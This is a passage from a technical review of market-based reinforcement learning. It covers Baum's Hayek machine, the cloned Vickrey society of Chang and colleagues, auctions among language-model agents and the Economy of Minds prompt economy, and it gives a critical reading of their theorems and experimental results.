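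Genetic programming, which breeds whole programs by mutating them and exchanging their parts, used the same language as Hayek3. The best genetic programming run solved 70 per cent of three-block problems and 30 per cent of four-block problems. A hill-climbing search through programs solved problems with about four blocks.

Planning programs did better, but on a different task. They are given the goal and search for a solution to each problem separately. Until about 1998, the best of them could handle about five blocks. Koehler's planner then solved a related 100-block problem in 11 minutes, although all the blocks started unstacked on the table.

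The market may not explain the whole difference. Baum and Durdanovic also tested a system that searched for an evaluation formula in Hayek3's own language but judged the world after every single move. It solved only problems with fewer than ten blocks. They concluded that learning sequences of moves is critical, because one move rarely makes progress that a simple formula can detect. The programs in Hayek3 bid on the result of a whole sequence. Genetic programming could also produce long sequences but did badly, so that ability was not enough. The size of the gap also calls for some caution because the same team built and tuned all the learning methods it compared.

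### What happened when the rules changed

To test the economic explanation more directly, Baum and Durdanovic changed the rules of Hayek3. In some runs they let money enter without a reward from the environment, for example by giving new programs outside funds. Bugs in the code also let money in more than once. Each time, the population learned to exploit the source of money and stopped cooperating on the problem. When they raised the tax per instruction too far, money drained away faster than rewards could replace it, and the economy collapsed into essentially random programs. They reported these outcomes without figures.

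Baum and Durdanovic also tried choosing the winner of each auction by lottery, with chances proportional to the bids, as in Wilson's ZCS, and changed nothing else. The system never solved problems of more than six blocks, even with NumCorrect, and made no progress on Rubik's cube. They regarded the lottery as a violation of property rights, because an owner that values the world most can lose it to a lower bidder.

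Another effect of the lottery could explain the failure just as well. Hayek3 normally picks the best of about 1,000 proposals. Under the lottery, if 999 programs bid 50 and one bids 51, the best proposal wins only about once in 1,000 auctions. A system that usually carries out a mediocre proposal would do badly under any ownership rules. In the runs with created money, the highest bidder still won every auction, so those runs are better evidence that the accounting matters.

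In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber distinguish the two rules when they describe earlier systems. They consider Schmidhuber's PSALMs of 1987, a family of self-modifying learning systems, the first to conserve money. But one of these, PSALM3, did not strictly enforce ownership, so its subagents could take money from others and use it in ways that did not help the system.

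### Rubik's cube and Rush Hour

The system learned to do about half the work of solving a Rubik's cube. Given a function that counted correct squares, it solved 80 per cent of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40 per cent of those scrambled with 30. In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic scrambled the cube fully and paid for partial success. One population learned to place about ten of the small cubes in a fixed order, or to complete the first layer and two pieces of the middle layer.

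All the versions improved for a few days and then stopped. As more of the cube becomes correct, further progress requires longer sequences of turns that leave the finished part intact. A program that contains only half of such a sequence earns no money, because half the sequence is useless by itself. The market can divide a problem among many programs only if each piece is short enough for random mutation to find.

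Rush Hour comes with 40 puzzles. Baum and Durdanovic began the training with easier versions, with some of the cars removed, and gave a far larger reward for solving a complete puzzle. A typical population could solve about five complete puzzles, and the best could solve nine. Across all runs the system solved 15 different puzzles, none of them among the last 19 in the manufacturer's order. Genetic programming with the same instructions learned some of the easier versions but never solved a complete puzzle, even when it trained on puzzle 1 alone.

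### Programs that create other programs

Random mutation is a crude way to produce new programs, so Baum and Durdanovic also let the economy learn how to produce them, which they call metalearning. Programs called creation agents write new programs or modify existing ones by searching for a pattern in the code and replacing it. They do not bid or act themselves. A creation agent supplies the new program's starting capital and receives a share of its profits. If the new program is a modification, the creation agent splits that share equally with the holders of intellectual property in the original. Creation agents that invest badly lose their money and disappear.

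As a control, Baum and Durdanovic let creation agents run as usual but replaced everything they created with ordinary mutants. After a week, the system with working creation agents performed 30 to 50 per cent better than this control, so the creation agents had learned something useful about writing programs. But the pattern matching took so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler version without creation agents. Baum and Durdanovic concluded that metalearning was probably not practical with their methods, though it might be with a more powerful language and on harder problems.

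### A reimplementation, and one bit of memory

Baum and Durdanovic doubted that the language of Hayek3 could express a program for stacks of any height. Their next version, Hayek4, used a language of rules that match and rewrite strings of symbols, which can express any computation. They reported that it evolved a general solution to Blocks World. According to Kwee and colleagues, this solution has five rules.

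In 2001 Kwee and colleagues, at the Swiss institute IDSIA, had difficulty reproducing this. When they put the five rules in by hand, their system built stacks of 20 blocks within 800 problems and 30 within 1,000. When they let programs create children, even without mutation, progress was much slower, probably because the newcomers always outbid the programs that worked. Starting from nothing, the system typically got stuck at five blocks. "Making Hayek stable still seems to remain an art", they wrote, whereas Baum and Durdanovic had found Hayek3 largely insensitive to its settings. The two findings concern different versions of Hayek, and Kwee and colleagues had also changed some details, including the size of the reward and the way bids adjust. Still, their result suggests that the three rules may not be enough to make an economy stable.

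Kwee and colleagues then gave the system a memory. Its programs had reacted only to the present state of the world, which is not enough when two situations look the same but need different actions. They tested it in a small maze with a starting point on each side and food in the middle. A program could sense only the four neighbouring cells. One position on the left route looked the same as one on the right, but the correct move was east from the left position and west from the right one.

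The memory was a single bit, which programs could read and change as part of the world they bought. After about 1,000 attempts, the system had learned to set the bit to 0 on the left route and 1 on the right before reaching the confusing position. A different program then took over in each case. The population had at times exceeded 1,000, but only eight programs remained at the end. Their bids had all converged to 100, the full reward, and their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951.

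The solution contained one unnecessary step. If the robot started on the left with the bit at 0, one program set the bit to 1, another moved north, and a third set the bit back to 0. A more general rule for moving north would have made the first change unnecessary. The market did little to eliminate this step, because a program that buys the world for 100 and sells it for 100 loses only the small tax on its computing time.

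## Auctions in which honest bidding is optimal: the cloned Vickrey society

Baum's Hayek machine gave programs a reason to underbid, because each winner paid its own bid. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues looked for a payment rule without this flaw in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They treated each of an agent's possible actions as a separate learner that maximizes only its own profit, and asked which auction would lead these learners to choose the best actions for the agent as a whole. They knew of no proof that any earlier scheme, including Holland's and Baum's, achieved this. Sutton had proved that temporal-difference learning converges, but his proof does not cover competition between bidders.

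The setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a decision problem with many steps. It has states, actions, a reward for each step, and a rule for how likely each action is to lead to each next state. A discount factor γ, usually just below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards. The Q-value of an action is what the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards:

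Q(state, action) = expected value of [reward + γ × highest Q in the next state]

Each subagent controls one action. If every subagent bids the Q-value of its action, the highest bidder has the best action, and the auction carries out the optimal policy. Baum had observed this informally. But a self-interested subagent also needs a reason to bid its Q-value and a way to learn that value.

### Why the winner should pay the second price

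Suppose Door can earn 10 coins from the robot in its current state. If the winner pays its own bid, Door gains nothing by winning at 10 but keeps 4 coins if it wins at 6. Door therefore bids less than the robot is worth to it, by an amount that depends on how it expects its rivals to bid. In the textbook case, each bidder's value is drawn independently and uniformly from the same range starting at zero. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the equilibrium bid for n bidders in this case as (n−1)/n of the bidder's value, so with two bidders, each bids half its value.

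The bidder with the highest value still wins in that case, because everyone underbids by the same proportion. When bidders differ, one with a lower value can win. Door might bid 5 because it expects its rival to offer about 4. If the rival, to whom the robot is worth 7, offers 6 instead, it wins and the robot takes the worse action. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) study how much value a single auction can lose in this way in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*. At equilibrium, the winner's value averages at least 63 per cent of the best bidder's. The guarantee rises to 82 per cent if the second-best bidder's value is always at least half the average top value. Losses were often much smaller in their simulated auctions between language models.

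A Vickrey auction removes the reason to underbid. If the highest rival bid, p, is below 10, Door wins with a bid of 10 and pays p. Any other winning bid would cost the same, and a lower bid might lose. If p is above 10, winning would cost Door more than the robot is worth, and a bid of 10 avoids that. Bidding 10 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do, which makes it a dominant strategy.

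### What the previous owner receives

The second price works for a single auction, but in a sequence of auctions the previous owner also uses the payment to estimate what its action was worth. Suppose the subagent Charger has just charged the robot, and two subagents bid honestly for control of it. Control is worth 10 coins to one and 7 to the other, so the winner pays 7. If Charger receives those 7 coins, it will value the charged state at 7, although the agent can earn 10 from there.

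This error can change what the agent does. Suppose another subagent could have moved the robot to a state for which two bidders would each offer 8 coins. That subagent can expect 8 coins, while Charger can expect only 7, so Charger loses the earlier auction and the agent earns 8 instead of 10.

The system could instead pay Charger the top bid of 10 and still charge the winner 7, but it would then have to create 3 coins. The winner could also bid 100 and still pay 7, which would lead Charger to treat a state worth 10 as worth 100. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

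They solve this by giving every subagent a duplicate with the same action. Each duplicate values the robot as its original does, so there are now four bids (10, 10, 7 and 7) instead of two, and the second-highest is 10. The winner pays 10 and Charger receives 10. They call the result a cloned Vickrey society. The table shows the three payment rules they considered, assuming that everyone bids honestly.

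| Payment rule | Without duplicates | With duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | Winner pays 10, previous owner receives 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Vickrey | Winner pays 7, previous owner receives 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Credit-conserving Vickrey | Winner pays 7, previous owner receives 7 | 10 and 10 |

The bucket brigade's figures look right even without duplicates, but bidders under that rule have no reason to bid honestly. With duplicates, the winner makes no profit under any of the three rules. Bidding less wouldn't help, because the duplicate would then win and the original winner would still make nothing.

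### The theorem and its limits

The winner of each auction receives:

profit = reward + γ × highest bid for the next state − second-highest bid for the current state

Losers receive nothing. By the theorem, it is a Nash equilibrium in a cloned society with these payoffs for every subagent to bid the Q-value of its action. At that equilibrium, the winner pays what it bid, so the trades conserve money.

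The argument is easiest to follow when the problem has a fixed last step. Nobody can resell the final state, so each subagent's value in the last auction is the reward it would earn, and honest bidding is dominant. One step earlier, the resale price is then the true value of the final state, so honest bidding is again best. The same reasoning works back to the first step. In such problems, honest bidding is also the only equilibrium that survives repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse. For problems without a fixed end, the theorem proves only that the honest equilibrium exists.

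The theorem assumes that:

- bids can depend on the full current state;
- there is a finite list of actions, each with at least two subagents;
- one subagent acts at a time;
- each subagent maximizes its profit on the current transaction;
- a subagent can bid any amount.

The last assumption removes wealth from the design. In Hayek3 a program could bid no more than it owned, and poor programs disappeared. Here profit is only a training signal. It doesn't accumulate into a balance that limits later bids, so a subagent can't go bankrupt, and past winnings can't keep it in control.

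In a Nash equilibrium, no subagent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs. Learning may not lead there, and there may be more than one equilibrium. Chang and colleagues give an example in which one subagent values a state at 1 and another values it at 2. If the first bids 100 and the second bids 0, the first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second would have to bid more than 100 to win, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither can gain by changing its bid, so the subagent that values the state less stays in control.

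Chang and colleagues expected duplicates to prevent this by adding competition. If a subagent and its duplicate both bid 100, the winner pays 100 and learns that its bid was far too high. But if the duplicate learns separately, it could also settle on bidding 0, and the bad equilibrium would remain. In most of their experiments, duplicates used the same neural network, so one could not keep bidding 0 while the other bid 100. They also tried separate networks and found little difference in overall performance.

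### How the subagents learn

The subagents don't know their Q-values at the start, so the algorithm uses observed bids instead. After each episode, it calculates the winner's profit at every step from the reward and the recorded bids, and sets the losers' profit to zero. When the two highest bids are equal, the winner's profit is the difference between the two sides of the equation for Q, which is zero when the bids are correct. A subagent can therefore improve its estimate from one transaction at a time, without considering its later profits or the agent's overall goal.

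Each subagent draws a bid between 0 and 1 from a probability distribution that its neural network computes from the state. Chang and colleagues trained these networks with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes successful choices more likely but limits the size of each change. PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from episodes produced by the current bidding rules. In principle, any other reinforcement-learning method could train the subagents.

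When bids are random, money may not be conserved, even with duplicates. A subagent and its duplicate draw their bids separately from the same distribution, so the highest and second-highest bids usually differ a little. The three payment rules, which are equivalent in the theorem, then give different results. The bucket brigade and the credit-conserving rule still pass on exactly what the winner pays, but the plain Vickrey rule pays out more than it takes in.

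### Experiments with payment rules

The simplest test had one state and four actions, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. In each round, Chang and colleagues left out some subagents at random, so that those with poor actions sometimes won and could learn what those actions were worth. The Vickrey auction with duplicates produced bids closer to the true rewards, and better choices of actions, than a first-price auction, a Vickrey auction without duplicates, or a version in which winners paid nothing.

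A second test, Chain, had six positions in a row. One subagent could move left and the other right, and the society earned 0.8 if it reached the right-hand end within 20 steps. Without duplicates, none of the payment rules led to the optimal policy. Bids fell close to zero under the bucket brigade, because each winner tried to pay as little as possible, and under the credit-conserving rule, because each sale passed back only the lower bid. The plain Vickrey rule produced bids near the correct values, but even with duplicates it also produced a bubble in which the subagent for moving left outbid the one for moving right. The credit-conserving rule with duplicates came closest to the correct values and learned fastest.

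The third test, Duality, shows how the credit-conserving rule can go wrong even when every subagent knows what its purchase is worth. The agent can earn 0.5 per step indefinitely by alternating between two states, X and Y. It can also stay in Y for 0.3 per step. A wrong move in X leads to endless losses, so only one of the two subagents bids more than zero there. Without duplicates:

1. X sells for the second-highest bid, which is 0.
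2. Moving from Y to X therefore appears to be worth only its immediate reward of 0.5.
3. The subagent that stays in Y earns 0.3 and can sell Y back to itself for the second-highest bid, which is 0.5. Ignoring the discount, it values staying at 0.8.
4. It wins every auction in Y, and the agent remains there for 0.3 per step.

With duplicates, the price of X reflects the rewards that follow, and the society learned to earn more.

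These results are averages over three runs for the first test and five for the other two. They support the case for duplicates, but the problems have at most a few states and two to four distinct actions.

### Larger tasks and transfer

Chang and colleagues also used subagents that controlled whole skills. In two simulated rooms, one skill opened a red door, another reached a green square and a third reached a blue square. They trained the skills beforehand and kept them fixed, so the society only had to learn when to use each one. The society was first rewarded for reaching the green square, then for reaching the blue one. It learned the first task faster than a single PPO policy choosing among the same skills, and adapted much faster to the second. A policy that chose individual movements never solved the first task.

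In their plain-language account, *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020), Chang and Kaushik add that a larger share of the single policy's weights changed during the transfer. They suggest that the policy adapted more slowly because its parameters depended more on one another.

In another task, the society had to straighten images of handwritten digits that had been turned 60 degrees one way or the other and then shifted in one of four directions. Six subagents, each with a duplicate, could rotate or shift the image, and the society earned 1 if a ready-made classifier then recognized the digit. Its average reward was 0.933. This shows that the society can combine operations, but not that an auction is a good way to do it, because the result wasn't compared with another method.

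### Which part of the design helps with transfer

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment*, tried to explain the advantage in transfer. If the addressee's door needs a different key, the robot should change only its last move. That requires feedback that can change one decision without altering the others.

They expressed this in terms of algorithmic independence. Two strings are algorithmically independent if knowing one doesn't help to compress the other. A learning method assigns credit in a modular way if its feedback signals for different decisions are algorithmically independent, given the record of the episode and the learner's previous state. No general procedure can calculate algorithmic independence, so they devised a test based on the method's causal graph, which maps what each calculation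 depends on. A method fails the test if a hidden quantity affects the feedback for more than one decision.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO fail because they adjust action probabilities, which must sum to one. Methods that add up rewards over several steps fail because several decisions share the sum. Temporal-difference methods that look one step ahead pass, provided that no two steps in the sequence lead to the same next state, which excludes an agent that keeps alternating between two states, as in Duality. Decisions also need separate parameters to remain independent.

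The cloned Vickrey society met these conditions, and Chang and colleagues knew of no other method using neural networks that did. But they noted that existing one-step methods could easily meet them too if each action had a separate network. The explanation therefore depends on one-step feedback and separate networks. An auction provides both, but an ordinary learner with a central chooser could too.

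The experiments compared the society with PPO and with a version of PPO that had a separate network for each action. In one task, the learner had to open doors A, B and C in order, and then learn the sequence A, B, D. All three methods learned the original task at a similar rate, but the society needed 13.9 times fewer samples than PPO to learn the new one, and 6.1 times fewer than PPO with separate networks. The society needed fewer samples in all nine transfer tests, each with ten runs, but this was its best result. It took about six hours to train on ten million samples, while either version of PPO took about three, so its largest advantage falls to about seven times when measured in computing time.

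A test of forgetting gave a less clear result. The learners mastered one task, switched to another that used different actions, and then returned to the first. The society relearned the first task more than ten times as efficiently as PPO, but PPO with separate networks did just as well. Separate parameters seem to have been enough to prevent forgetting here, without independent feedback. Chang and colleagues acknowledged this and said they had no theory of when separate parameters matter more and when independent feedback does.

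### Costs, and attempts to scale the idea

The guarantee requires at least two subagents for every action, which is easy when an action is a button or a fixed skill but takes more compute when each subagent is a large model. Only one subagent can own the world at a time, so the design cannot divide a task between subagents working in parallel. The set of subagents is also fixed. People supplied the actions or trained the skills in advance, whereas the Hayek machine had to discover useful programs.

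In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extended the framework to language models but dropped exact duplicates. They objected that a winner with a perfect duplicate makes no profit, so a model's owner would have no reason to enter it in such a market, let alone copy it. This objection is strong for a market among companies but matters less inside a single agent, whose designer can include the duplicates.

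They replaced duplicates with competitors that did similar work at different costs or with different instructions. In a simulated translation market with only one translator for each pair of languages, both the first-price and the credit-conserving auction collapsed. A translator with no rival paid almost nothing for the text, so the translator before it could not cover its costs and left the market. Its exit removed competition from earlier steps, and the failure spread backward. The plain Vickrey rule needed large subsidies. With four similar translators for each pair, every method they tried reached a high success rate.

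Gemp and colleagues chose the first-price auction for their larger tests. They trained small networks to set how far each agent should underbid, and left the language models fixed. In one test, agents had to search four collections of invented documents and combine what they found. The market answered 73.4 per cent of questions correctly, at a cost of 0.102 cents per question. A single controller using the same small model scored 48.4 per cent for 0.035 cents, and one using a larger model scored 78.8 per cent for 1.06 cents. When the bidders were trained with PPO, as in the 2020 experiments, the market scored only 40 per cent. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, the market scored 85.0 per cent and the single controller with the same model scored 84.8, but the market cost about eight times as much.

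These markets also relied on a central assessor, a language model that scored at every step how useful each agent would be. In the document test, it was instructed to give the agent that writes the answer a score of 0 or 1 out of 10 until the necessary facts were available, and 8 to 10 afterwards. Much of the knowledge about which agent should act next therefore came from the assessor, which the single controllers did not have.

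This work tests the 2020 framework on much harder tasks, but it doesn't test the cloned Vickrey society itself, because it uses neither the second price nor the duplicates. *Economy of Minds* also charges winners their own bids, and according to Gemp and colleagues, its agents don't take part in a way that maximizes their profit. None of the later markets that Gemp and colleagues discuss combines second prices with duplicates, the design for which Chang and colleagues proved their theorem.

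## Markets of language-model agents: Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds*, published in June 2026 by Zhenting Qi of Harvard and colleagues at Harvard and MIT, uses prompts as subagents. They all run on one language model with fixed weights, so they differ only in their instructions. *Economy of Minds* takes its payment rule from Holland's classifier systems and its auction for control from Baum's Hayek machine. Baum's subagents were programs that evolved from random code, while Chang and colleagues used learners that each controlled one fixed action.

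### How the economy runs

Each subagent has a wake-up condition, a prompt with instructions for the model, a fixed bid and a balance of wealth. The wake-up condition is a yes-or-no question about the work so far, such as whether there is a new calculation to check. At every step the model answers this question for each subagent. Among the subagents with a yes, the highest bidder acts and pays the previous winner. The last winner collects the reward for the finished task.

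Subagents also pay rent every few tasks, so one that never acts eventually runs out of money. The algorithm removes any subagent that goes bankrupt. If the bankruptcy happens during a task, the algorithm restores the survivors' earlier balances and reruns the task, which cancels whatever the bankrupt subagent had paid them.

A prompt generator creates new subagents by either making a small change to the prompt of the richest subagent ("exploitation") or rewriting the prompt of a bankrupt or very poor one to correct its failures ("exploration"). Hayek3 relied mainly on random mutation, whereas this generator can base its changes on what went wrong.

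Each new subagent starts with a fixed sum, which the published algorithm does not deduct from its parent. This adds money to the market that no task has earned, as happened in the runs where Hayek3's programs stopped cooperating. A new subagent outbids every other subagent that wakes with it, so the subagent that acted just before it receives an unusually large payment from this unearned money. Repeating a task after a bankruptcy cancels some of these windfalls, but a new subagent that loses its money slowly still passes it on to other subagents.

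### What a frozen bid costs

The first time a newcomer wakes, the algorithm looks at the rivals that wake at the same step and sets its bid by what the team calls the novice rule:

newcomer's bid = highest rival bid + a small random amount

The bid never changes after that. Every newcomer that wakes therefore gets at least one turn, however poor it is. The rule also prevents strategic underbidding, as Holland's bid formula did.

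The newcomer usually gets more than one turn, though, because its bid stays above those of the same rivals. It keeps winning until it goes bankrupt or a later arrival outbids it. Suppose an incumbent earns 10 coins whenever it acts in a certain situation, and bids 6. A newcomer that earns only 8 there enters at 6.1 and profits by 1.9 each time. The incumbent stops acting but still pays rent, so unless it earns money elsewhere it disappears, although it was the better of the two. The price can rise above 8, where only a better subagent can survive, but only after more newcomers enter.

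A frozen bid also ties a skill to one price. If the value of a situation falls from 10 coins to 5, a subagent that bids 6 loses money on every turn, even if no rival does the job better. It could make a profit again if it could lower its bid to 4. Because it can't, it goes bankrupt, and the prompt generator has to recreate its skill in a new subagent with a different bid.

Unlike a program in Hayek3, a subagent with a frozen bid offers the same amount whenever it wakes, however far the work has progressed. In one recorded science task, an executer, which does the derivations, and a verifier, which checks them, took two turns each before a third role gave the answer. Suppose one subagent filled each role, with the executer bidding 5 and the verifier 7. The verifier pays 7 for its first check and receives only 5 when the executer resumes. It pays 7 again for its second check, so the answering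 subagent must bid at least 9 for the verifier to break even over the whole task, whatever its checks were worth.

### What the theorems assume

In an appendix to *Economy of Minds*, the team proves that prices can still become accurate, through births and deaths instead of revised bids. Let V\*(x) be the most that any subagent can expect to earn by acting in situation x, including what the next winner pays it. Let ε be the largest amount that the novice rule can add. In the long run, the highest bid among the survivors at x satisfies:

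V\*(x) − ε ≤ highest surviving bid ≤ V\*(x)

The upper limit holds because a subagent that pays more than it earns eventually goes bankrupt. For the lower limit, suppose the highest surviving bid is well below V\*(x). Sooner or later the generator produces a nearly optimal newcomer, which slightly outbids the incumbents and still makes a profit. Each such newcomer has some chance of lasting forever, so over unlimited time one does.

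The theorem requires earnings at x to keep the same distribution over time, but earnings include the next winner's bid, which changes as the population changes. The proof also counts only the money a subagent makes at x, while its single bid applies in every situation where it wakes. A subagent can therefore overpay in one situation and survive on what it earns in another, as Grefenstette's rule R6 did. Finally, the result describes what happens given unlimited time, whereas the team trained its societies on between 30 and 100 tasks in the domains that had a stream of tasks.

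Two further theorems compare the auction with an ideal coordinator. If the winner at every step is within a small margin ε of the best choice, the total loss is at most the discounted sum of ε over all steps. If every eligible subagent's bid is within a shrinking margin of its true value, the average loss shrinks to zero. Both results follow quickly from their premises, but the second premise fits this system poorly. It requires accurate bids from every eligible subagent in every situation, while bankruptcy directly tests only the winners. Rent removes idle subagents whether or not their bids were accurate.

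The team also considers collusion. Payments between members of a group cancel out, so the group can survive even if some members lose money to others, as long as it takes in enough from outside. Bankruptcy is sure to eliminate colluding subagents only if every surviving part of the group would lose money in its dealings with the rest. Otherwise a cartel may persist or become a monopoly.

### Results on five kinds of task

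The team tested the economy in five domains and restricted the subagents in each so that none could do the whole task well alone. On MATH, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels, planners, executers and verifiers could each write only 64 to 256 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. For questions about company filings, each founding subagent either had one tool or could only submit the answer. In the science tasks, separate subagents recalled background knowledge, planned, derived and checked.

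The other two domains were searches for a better design. One task was to arrange the calculations for 24 parts of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, on a chip to reduce energy use multiplied by running time. The other, Cloudcast, was to improve a program that sends data between cloud regions as cheaply as possible.

| Domain and model | Size | The economy | Complete agents | Other methods |
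|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 training problems | 43.9% mean, 57.0% best | 51.9% | – |
| MATH, Gemma-2-9B | 100 training problems | 45.1% | 44.3% | – |
| Finance | 30 training, 20 test | 52.5% mean, 65.0% best | ReAct 45.0%, GEA 50.0% | Debate 50.0% |
| Science, Gemini-3-Flash | 40 training, 20 test | 8.5% mean, 20.0% best | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best | – |
| Chip design, Gemma-4-31B | 24 parts | 39.3 (lower is better) | ReAct 43.1 | DOSA 80.2 |
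| Cloudcast, GPT-5-mini | 3 attempts, 30 episodes each | $673 mean, $657 best | OpenEvolve $930 | Best of 30 samples $999 |

A complete agent can use every tool and attempt the whole task. ReAct is a standard loop in which one such agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and GEA evolves complete agents that share experience. In the debate method, several restricted agents talk to one another without a market. DOSA is a specialized search method for chips that uses no language model. OpenEvolve uses a single coding agent to improve a program repeatedly.

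On MATH, the economy raises Llama's score from 15.9 per cent to a mean of 43.9, eight points below the complete agent's 51.9. The headline figure of 57.0, which beats the complete agent, comes from the best run. The 51.9 is the model's officially published score and not a run by the team, so the conditions may have differed. The mean is still a large gain for subagents that can write only a few sentences at a time. The results support the claim that the economy recovers much of the ability lost by splitting the task, but they don't show that it usually beats the same model working alone.

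On the finance tasks, the headline score rises from 45.0 to 60.0 per cent after training. The test has only 20 questions, each worth five points, so the society leads ReAct by three questions and GEA and debate by two. With the mean score of 52.5, its lead over ReAct is one and a half questions. If a system answers about half of such questions correctly, its score on a random set of 20 has a standard error of around 11 points, so these leads could easily disappear on another set.

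The science scores are lower and even less certain. The best Economy of Minds result, 20.0 per cent, is four correct answers out of 20, against one for GEA. On average, Economy of Minds answered fewer than two questions correctly and GEA less than half a question. The team took these figures from several checkpoints during training. Picking the best checkpoint by its score on the test questions favours lucky checkpoints, although the team picked GEA's best result the same way.

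In chip design, the economy's average of 39.3 is less than half of DOSA's 80.2. Most of that improvement comes from using a language model at all, since the complete agent with the same model reached 43.1. The economy's average is about 9 per cent lower than that. The gains were uneven. On four of the 24 parts the economy beat DOSA by factors between 12 and 37.5, while on at least one it did worse. Its best solutions repeatedly kept partial sums in fast storage on the chip, a pattern that engineers know works well for such calculations, although the prompts did not include it as a template.

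The economy's advantage is clearest on Cloudcast, where the mean cost of its three attempts is 28 per cent below OpenEvolve's cost. The economy ran for 30 episodes and OpenEvolve for 300 iterations, but these counts are not directly comparable because one episode could include up to 22 actions. The economy's advantage over the best of 30 samples is larger still. If each sample started afresh, as the name suggests, some of that advantage may arise because the economy continues from the last working program.

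### Which ingredients mattered

The team also removed parts of the system on the finance tasks, to find out what each contributed.

| Version | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without auctions | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |
| Single complete agent | 45.0% | 45.0% |

Removing the auctions lowered the average score by 4.5 points, less than one test question is worth, while removing exploration lowered it by 26.5. Without either exploration or exploitation, the mean fell below the 45.0 per cent that the society scored before any training. One likely reason is that only one subagent held each tool at the start, so a society that removes subagents without replacing them well can lose an ability it needs.

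Most of the measured benefit thus comes from rewriting prompts in response to failures and copying the successful ones. Wealth still determines which prompts the generator copies and which it corrects, but a simpler record of success might do the same, and these experiments didn't test one. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John 2026), an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, accurately reports that performance generally fell without elements such as the auction, but gives little idea of how small the fall was.

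On MATH, the team changed the amounts of money instead. Multiplying the rent by ten lowered the mean score from 43.9 to 41.8 per cent, multiplying rewards by four lowered it to 40.9, and cutting rewards to a fifth lowered it to 39.0. Average performance was not very sensitive to these settings, although the best run fell by at least ten points each time. A society that met easy problems first finished at about 57 per cent, compared with about 47 for one that met hard problems first.

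The main gap in the comparison is how much computation each approach uses. In one science task, a society of 12 subagents needed about 120 wake-up decisions to take ten actions. According to John, the team has so far tested societies of 10 to 17 subagents and plans to compare them with a stronger model and with a single model given more computation, all on equal budgets.

### What the prompts learned

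Descendants of one executer accounted for nine of the eleven successes on the 40 science training tasks. The executer's first prompt had four general instructions, including showing the algebra and tracking signs and units. After five rounds of changes, the prompt had eight, including comparing the number of independent equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations. The additions contained no facts about particular problems. An agent with a prompt shaped by tasks in cosmology, electrolyte chemistry and pharmacology then solved a task in platinum spectroscopy.

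*Economy of Minds* argues that such changes also shortened the work, because an executer that checks itself leaves less for the verifier to do. It compares the ten-step task, from early in training, with a later one that took three steps. The full list of successful paths shows no such trend. The first five average 5.0 steps and the last five 4.8, and the earliest path took only three.

In Cloudcast, the evaluator initially asked for a score whenever the code had changed, which wasted some calls on edits that made no difference. Before asking for a score, its descendants ran quick checks and then predicted how each of five test scenarios would change. Subagents in other roles learned similar habits, such as rereading a file after editing it.

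### An agent with every tool

A subagent that can do everything might take over and turn the society back into a single agent. To test this, the team added a generalist with all four finance tools to the usual specialists. The generalist's family grew briefly around tasks 11 and 12, then shrank back to one subagent for the rest of training, while the families that searched official filings and the web grew to between five and eight members each.

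The team's explanation is that a generalist's prompt has to cover too many duties. Its evolved instructions were broad, such as breaking the question into parts and checking that figures were consistent. The filings specialist learned to match the exact company, document type and fiscal year, and to avoid confusing a total with the figure for one division. A narrow subagent makes the same kind of mistake repeatedly, so the generator can write a specific rule against it.

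The frozen bid is another possible explanation. Suppose an untouched question is worth 2 coins and a nearly answered one is worth 9. Specialists that wake at only one stage can bid close to those amounts, but a generalist that wakes at both stages has a single bid. If it bids 6, it overpays for the early step and loses the late step to a specialist that bids 9. It could therefore do badly even if it were as good as the specialists at both steps. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the test with bids that depend on the state of the work. The complete agent scored only 45.0 per cent on these tasks, so the test does not show what would happen if a much stronger subagent joined.

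### Markets with more than one good

Only one subagent can act at a time in this economy, as in Baum's and Chang's. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, call this design a deep market, because the whole state passes through a sequence of owners. They had already suggested building one from language models, with each winner adding a step to a shared chain of reasoning. They also proposed a wide market, which divides the state into goods that many subagents can own and change at once.

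In an office with several robots, the goods could include battery charge and letters. One subagent might buy a letter and two units of charge to make a delivery, while another buys charge to move boxes on a different floor. Neither has to work out what the whole office is worth. In a wide market of language models, a subagent could bid to read one part of a shared text, so payments would show more precisely which contributions were useful.

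Divisible goods make it much harder to set prices. A delivery subagent can't bid for each good separately, because a letter is useless to it without charge. The market needs prices at which buyers take exactly what exists and each gets the bundle it likes best for the money. Finding such prices is often computationally intractable. Raising the price of whatever is in short supply works when goods can replace one another, but letters and charge are needed together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume that some procedure finds the prices and leave open how to do it.

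Ownership also becomes less clear if subagents see only part of the state, because they bid on what they observe but the market has to divide up the hidden state behind it. The definition also requires that each subagent's actions affect only its own goods. A robot that uses its own charge but blocks a corridor would violate this, unless corridor space were also a good. The proposal includes no experiments, and its authors say it remains to be seen how ordinary reinforcement-learning problems would fit.

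### Prices, backpropagation and neural networks

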